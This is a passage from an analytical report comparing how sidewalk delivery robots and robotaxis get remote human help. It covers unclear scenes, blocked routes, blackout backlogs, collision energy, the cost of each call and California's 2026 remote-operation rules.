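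That 1.8 minutes is an upper limit, and the real figure is probably much lower. It also doesn't measure how often people step in. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that none of the seven companies would disclose this. Waymo argued that the number of requests isn't very informative, because its cars resolve most of them on their own. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Waymo could publish how many answers changed what a car did.

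### Unclear scenes and blocked routes

Delivery robots and robotaxis differ most in when they request help. Under Starship's rule, a robot stops first, and then an assistant receives a notification. A Waymo car can request help while it is still moving, which makes sense when the aim is to avoid stopping. Among the delivery companies, only Avride has described anything similar, a cloud model that calls an assistant before the robot has stopped. Even if both industries published their requests per mile, the numbers would not be comparable, because a car that requests help early will make many requests that turn out to be unnecessary.

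All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. His office doubts this because, in a case examined by the US National Transportation Safety Board, a remote agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

A car can check some kinds of advice better than others. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in it, the car detects the cyclist and waits, as in a video that Waymo cites in its letter. But a car requests help interpreting a scene because its software is unsure, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Similarly, when an operator drove a Serve robot through police tape, the robot's emergency braking could have prevented a collision but could not detect that the street was closed.

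In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles blocking the route. By March 2026, better lane changing and avoidance had reduced that share to about 6 percent. This is the clearest published sign that software can nearly eliminate a trigger, but the figures are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show how often the vehicles needed help. The total could have fallen by 89 percent while other kinds of help stayed constant, or it could have stayed constant while the other kinds became more than nine times as common. Motional has not said which is closer to the truth.

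A sidewalk robot has more ways around an obstacle than a car does, since it can pull onto a verge or turn around within its own length. Passers-by can also clear more of the obstacles in its way, because one person can lift a fallen scooter but not a parked truck that is blocking a robotaxi.

### Crossing traffic

None of the seven robotaxi companies describes a rule like Serve's from 2022, which required a person to attend every intersection. Robotaxis pass through too many intersections for such a rule to be practical. They also cross faster than a robot moving at walking pace, drivers expect to see cars there, and a robotaxi's body protects the people inside.

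Among robotaxi triggers, traffic lights without power are the most similar to the crossings that make delivery robots call for help. Waymo designed its cars to treat these lights as four-way stops, but the cars occasionally asked a human agent to confirm that choice. On 20 December 2025, a blackout cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but requests for confirmation surged and the backlog delayed answers. Some cars then added to the congestion.

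The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by Waymo's cars during the blackout. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

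The blackout removed the usual advantage of a large shared pool of staff because many cars needed help at once. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. Delivery robots could have the same problem on a narrow sidewalk.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, much as Serve began with a person at every intersection. The change should reduce calls, and it is safer than only raising the threshold for asking, because the cars now have more information. A delivery fleet in the same blackout could also have faced many requests at once, but its robots would have waited at the curb.

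### Impacts, interference and lost connections

After an impact, Waymo involves people in stages, as Serve does. Waymo designed its system to alert staff in about a tenth of a second, and the car pulls over whether or not anyone confirms the crash. A senior U.S.-based team then deals with the rider, the police and any towing.

Pulling over clears the lane, but it is dangerous if somebody is under the car. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. A small sidewalk robot rarely has to choose between staying put and clearing the way, because it can wait where it is until a person has checked its surroundings.

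People interfere with both robotaxis and delivery robots. In 2023, activists immobilised robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A remote worker may understand at once what is happening but be unable to remove the cone, just as they may be unable to move a teenager who keeps stepping in front of a delivery robot. Thieves can also load a delivery robot into a van, which is hardly a concern with a car.

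Delivery companies have said little about what a robot does when it loses its connection, while robotaxi companies are much clearer. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over, and Motional's and Nuro's also bring themselves to a safe state. Aurora designed its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers a request, for example by leaving the freeway.

Markey's office argues that a car that stops when it loses contact must depend on its remote staff. That is true of the service, since these companies are evidently unwilling to continue a trip for long with nobody available to help. But a car that parks itself without a connection does not need a person for that manoeuvre, the one that matters most for safety at that moment.

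### Triggers with no counterpart

Sidewalk robots may need help when they tip over, cannot climb a curb or cannot press a crossing button, and these problems often require a person at the scene. Robotaxis do not face them in practice.

Robotaxi passengers create triggers that delivery robots lack. A rider in a Tesla robotaxi can request help and talk to staff over an audio link, even if the car has detected no problem. Tesla's staff can lock or unlock the doors, and Waymo's agents check whether a car is empty or dirty. A delivery robot has no passenger to report trouble that its sensors miss, which is one reason a direct line to staff for people on the sidewalk would be useful.

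| Trigger | Sidewalk robots | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear scene | Usually stop before a person helps | Waymo can ask while driving; Motional stops first |
| Blocked route | Wait, go around or reroute, then ask | Staff approve a plan or suggest a path |
| Crossing traffic | A person at every crossing at some companies, at least in the past | No routine handover; Waymo may ask at dark signals |
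| Impact | Serve's supervisor reviews the alert | Waymo's car pulls over and a senior team responds |
| Interference | Lifting, theft and deliberate blocking | Deliberate blocking, including cones on hoods |
| Lost connection | Mostly undisclosed | Car or truck brings itself to a safe stop |
| Tip-over, high curb or crossing button | Often needs someone on the spot | No practical counterpart |
| Passenger's request | No counterpart | Staff speak to the rider |

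### How much harm a collision can do

Starship says its robot weighs about 80 pounds (36 kg) and travels at about 4 mph (1.79 metres per second). Its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed, is therefore about 58 joules. A 2,200 kg car at 30 mph has about 200,000 joules, some 3,400 times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the difference for a pedestrian, because a car that hits a person hardly slows down and keeps most of its energy. A better measure is the energy that the collision itself absorbs, some of which goes into injury. If the vehicle and a standing person weighing 75 kg move off together after the impact, this is

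absorbed energy = ½ × (vehicle mass × 75) ÷ (vehicle mass + 75) × speed².

The table applies this to several vehicles at their top speed or at a speed mentioned above. The braking distances are based on a deceleration of 0.5 g, the rate Streeter gives for Serve's robots, and leave out reaction time.

| Vehicle | Speed | Total energy | Absorbed in hitting a 75 kg person | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
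| 36 kg robot (Starship) | 4 mph | 58 J | 39 J | 0.3 m |
| 100 kg robot (Baemin) | 9.3 mph | 870 J | 370 J | 1.8 m |
| 91 kg robot (Serve) | 11 mph | 1,100 J | 500 J | 2.5 m |
| 2,200 kg car | 2 mph | 880 J | 29 J | 0.1 m |
| 2,200 kg car | 10 mph | 22,000 J | 720 J | 2.0 m |
| 2,200 kg car | 30 mph | 200,000 J | 6,500 J | 18 m |

By this measure, the car at 30 mph is about 170 times as dangerous as Starship's robot. Serve's robot at full speed is roughly 13 times as dangerous as Starship's and a thirteenth as dangerous as the car. Going from 4 to 11 mph multiplies the energy of each kilogram by about 7.6, and Serve's robot is also two and a half times as heavy as Starship's. At 11 mph, it has about as much energy as an adult on a bicycle at the same speed. Serve's robots presumably go more slowly in crowds, so 11 mph is an upper limit.

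The calculation is only a rough guide to injury. A frail person can break a hip in a low-energy fall, and a car moving at 2 mph can still run someone over. Robots also spend the whole trip close to people on foot, while a curb separates most pedestrians from cars.

On the road, the robot's own energy matters much less. If a car hits it, or a driver swerves to avoid it and hits someone else, the energy comes from the car. A robot that misjudges a gap in 30 mph traffic can therefore help cause a crash as serious as one involving a robotaxi. This risk is the reason to involve a person at crossings, and making the robot lighter does little to reduce it.

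A delivery robot can cause harm even when it is stopped. A driver behind a stalled robotaxi can often change lanes, but a wheelchair user may have no other way off the road if a robot is blocking the curb ramp.

### What a stop costs and what a call costs

A stopped delivery robot usually delays one meal, while a stopped robotaxi delays its passenger and perhaps the traffic behind it. Delivery companies therefore have good reason to let their robots stop and call for help whenever their software is uncertain, and to let them wait longer for a response.

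Longer waits save money because operators spend less of their paid time idle. Suppose one operator costs $30 an hour and each call takes a minute. By the queue formula used earlier for delivery robots, a company that accepts an average wait of five minutes can keep the operator busy 83 percent of the time, so each call costs 60 cents. If the company wants an average wait of 30 seconds, the operator can be busy only a third of the time, and each call costs $1.50. A large shared pool like Waymo's narrows this cost difference on an ordinary day.

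Zoox's letter describes another way to protect response times. The company tracks in real time how busy its staff are, and if they have too much to do, it can bring in more people, move work to another center or offer fewer robotaxis. A delivery company could similarly accept fewer orders during a rush, though none has described such a rule.

Low speed also makes remote driving less risky. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car at 30 mph travels 4 metres and a robot at 4 mph about half a metre. This difference probably explains why Coco could begin with remote pilots while Waymo rejected remote driving. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows it, limits remotely driven cars to 10 mph, below the top speed of Serve's robots. At 11 mph, a robot travels 1.5 metres during the same delay, so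 faster delivery robots lose part of this advantage.

Low revenue, by contrast, gives delivery companies a reason to limit calls. Suppose a robotaxi fare is $20 and a delivery fee is $5. A 60-cent call would take 3 percent of the fare but 12 percent of the fee. Serve's actual figures suggest it can afford even less. Its revenue for the second quarter of 2026, divided by the hours its robots were available, comes to about $3.60 per robot-hour. That revenue includes its hospital robots and any income other than delivery fees. If an operator costs $30 an hour, two one-minute calls per robot-hour would cost $1, or 28 percent of revenue, before counting the operator's idle time.

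A new delivery company with few robots and investors who will accept losses can afford frequent calls and even full-time pilots, but the cost of each call matters more as the fleet grows. Robotaxi companies also have reason to reduce calls, but they charge more per trip and slow answers have worse consequences for them. They can therefore justify keeping more staff in reserve, though Waymo didn't have enough when traffic lights went out in San Francisco.

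### What the law requires

Rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026 distinguish remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who give information or advice. This closely matches the distinction between remote driving and remote guidance. Remote drivers need a permit, but the state dropped its plan to require one for assistants, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

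Remote drivers must have held a licence for three years and have no negligence points on it. Remote assistants need a valid licence, which can be foreign, so Waymo can continue to use staff in the Philippines. Both must be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies these requirements to commercial services as well as tests.

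Since July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. If officials close an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A 30-second limit like California's would have made the 53-minute hold during the blackout a clear violation.

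The state evidently does not require anyone to watch each car, since Waymo operates there commercially and says publicly that its agents do not monitor vehicles continuously. Before the 2026 revision, the rules defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it.

Companies must also report immobilisations, including how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But a stop counts only if the car was in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. If a car waits 20 minutes for advice and then drives off by itself, the stop does not count. Many of the 1,593 long stops in San Francisco might therefore never appear in these reports. Under a similar rule, sidewalk robot companies would not have to report most of the waits that matter to people trying to get past.

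Many US states regulate sidewalk robots separately from cars, as "personal delivery devices". These laws vary, so there is no uniform national duty to monitor a sidewalk robot. Serve Robotics tells investors that changes in these laws could materially affect its growth in new markets. Where a law requires monitoring, its effect depends heavily on what counts as monitoring. An operator watching two video feeds is clearly monitoring them, but an operator who is responsible for 20 robots and sees one only when the software assigns a task may not be. A strict reading would rule out Woowa's present system, while a loose one would permit almost any staffing level.

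South Korea's certification scheme sets speed limits by weight, so Woowa's lighter robot may travel at 15 km/h instead of 10. *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026) describes the scheme but doesn't mention any duty for a person to monitor the robot. Woowa cut the robot's weight by 8 percent to get under the 100 kg threshold, but at full speed the lighter robot has about twice as much kinetic energy as the old one had at its legal limit. A robot would have to weigh about 225 kg to have that much energy at 10 km/h.
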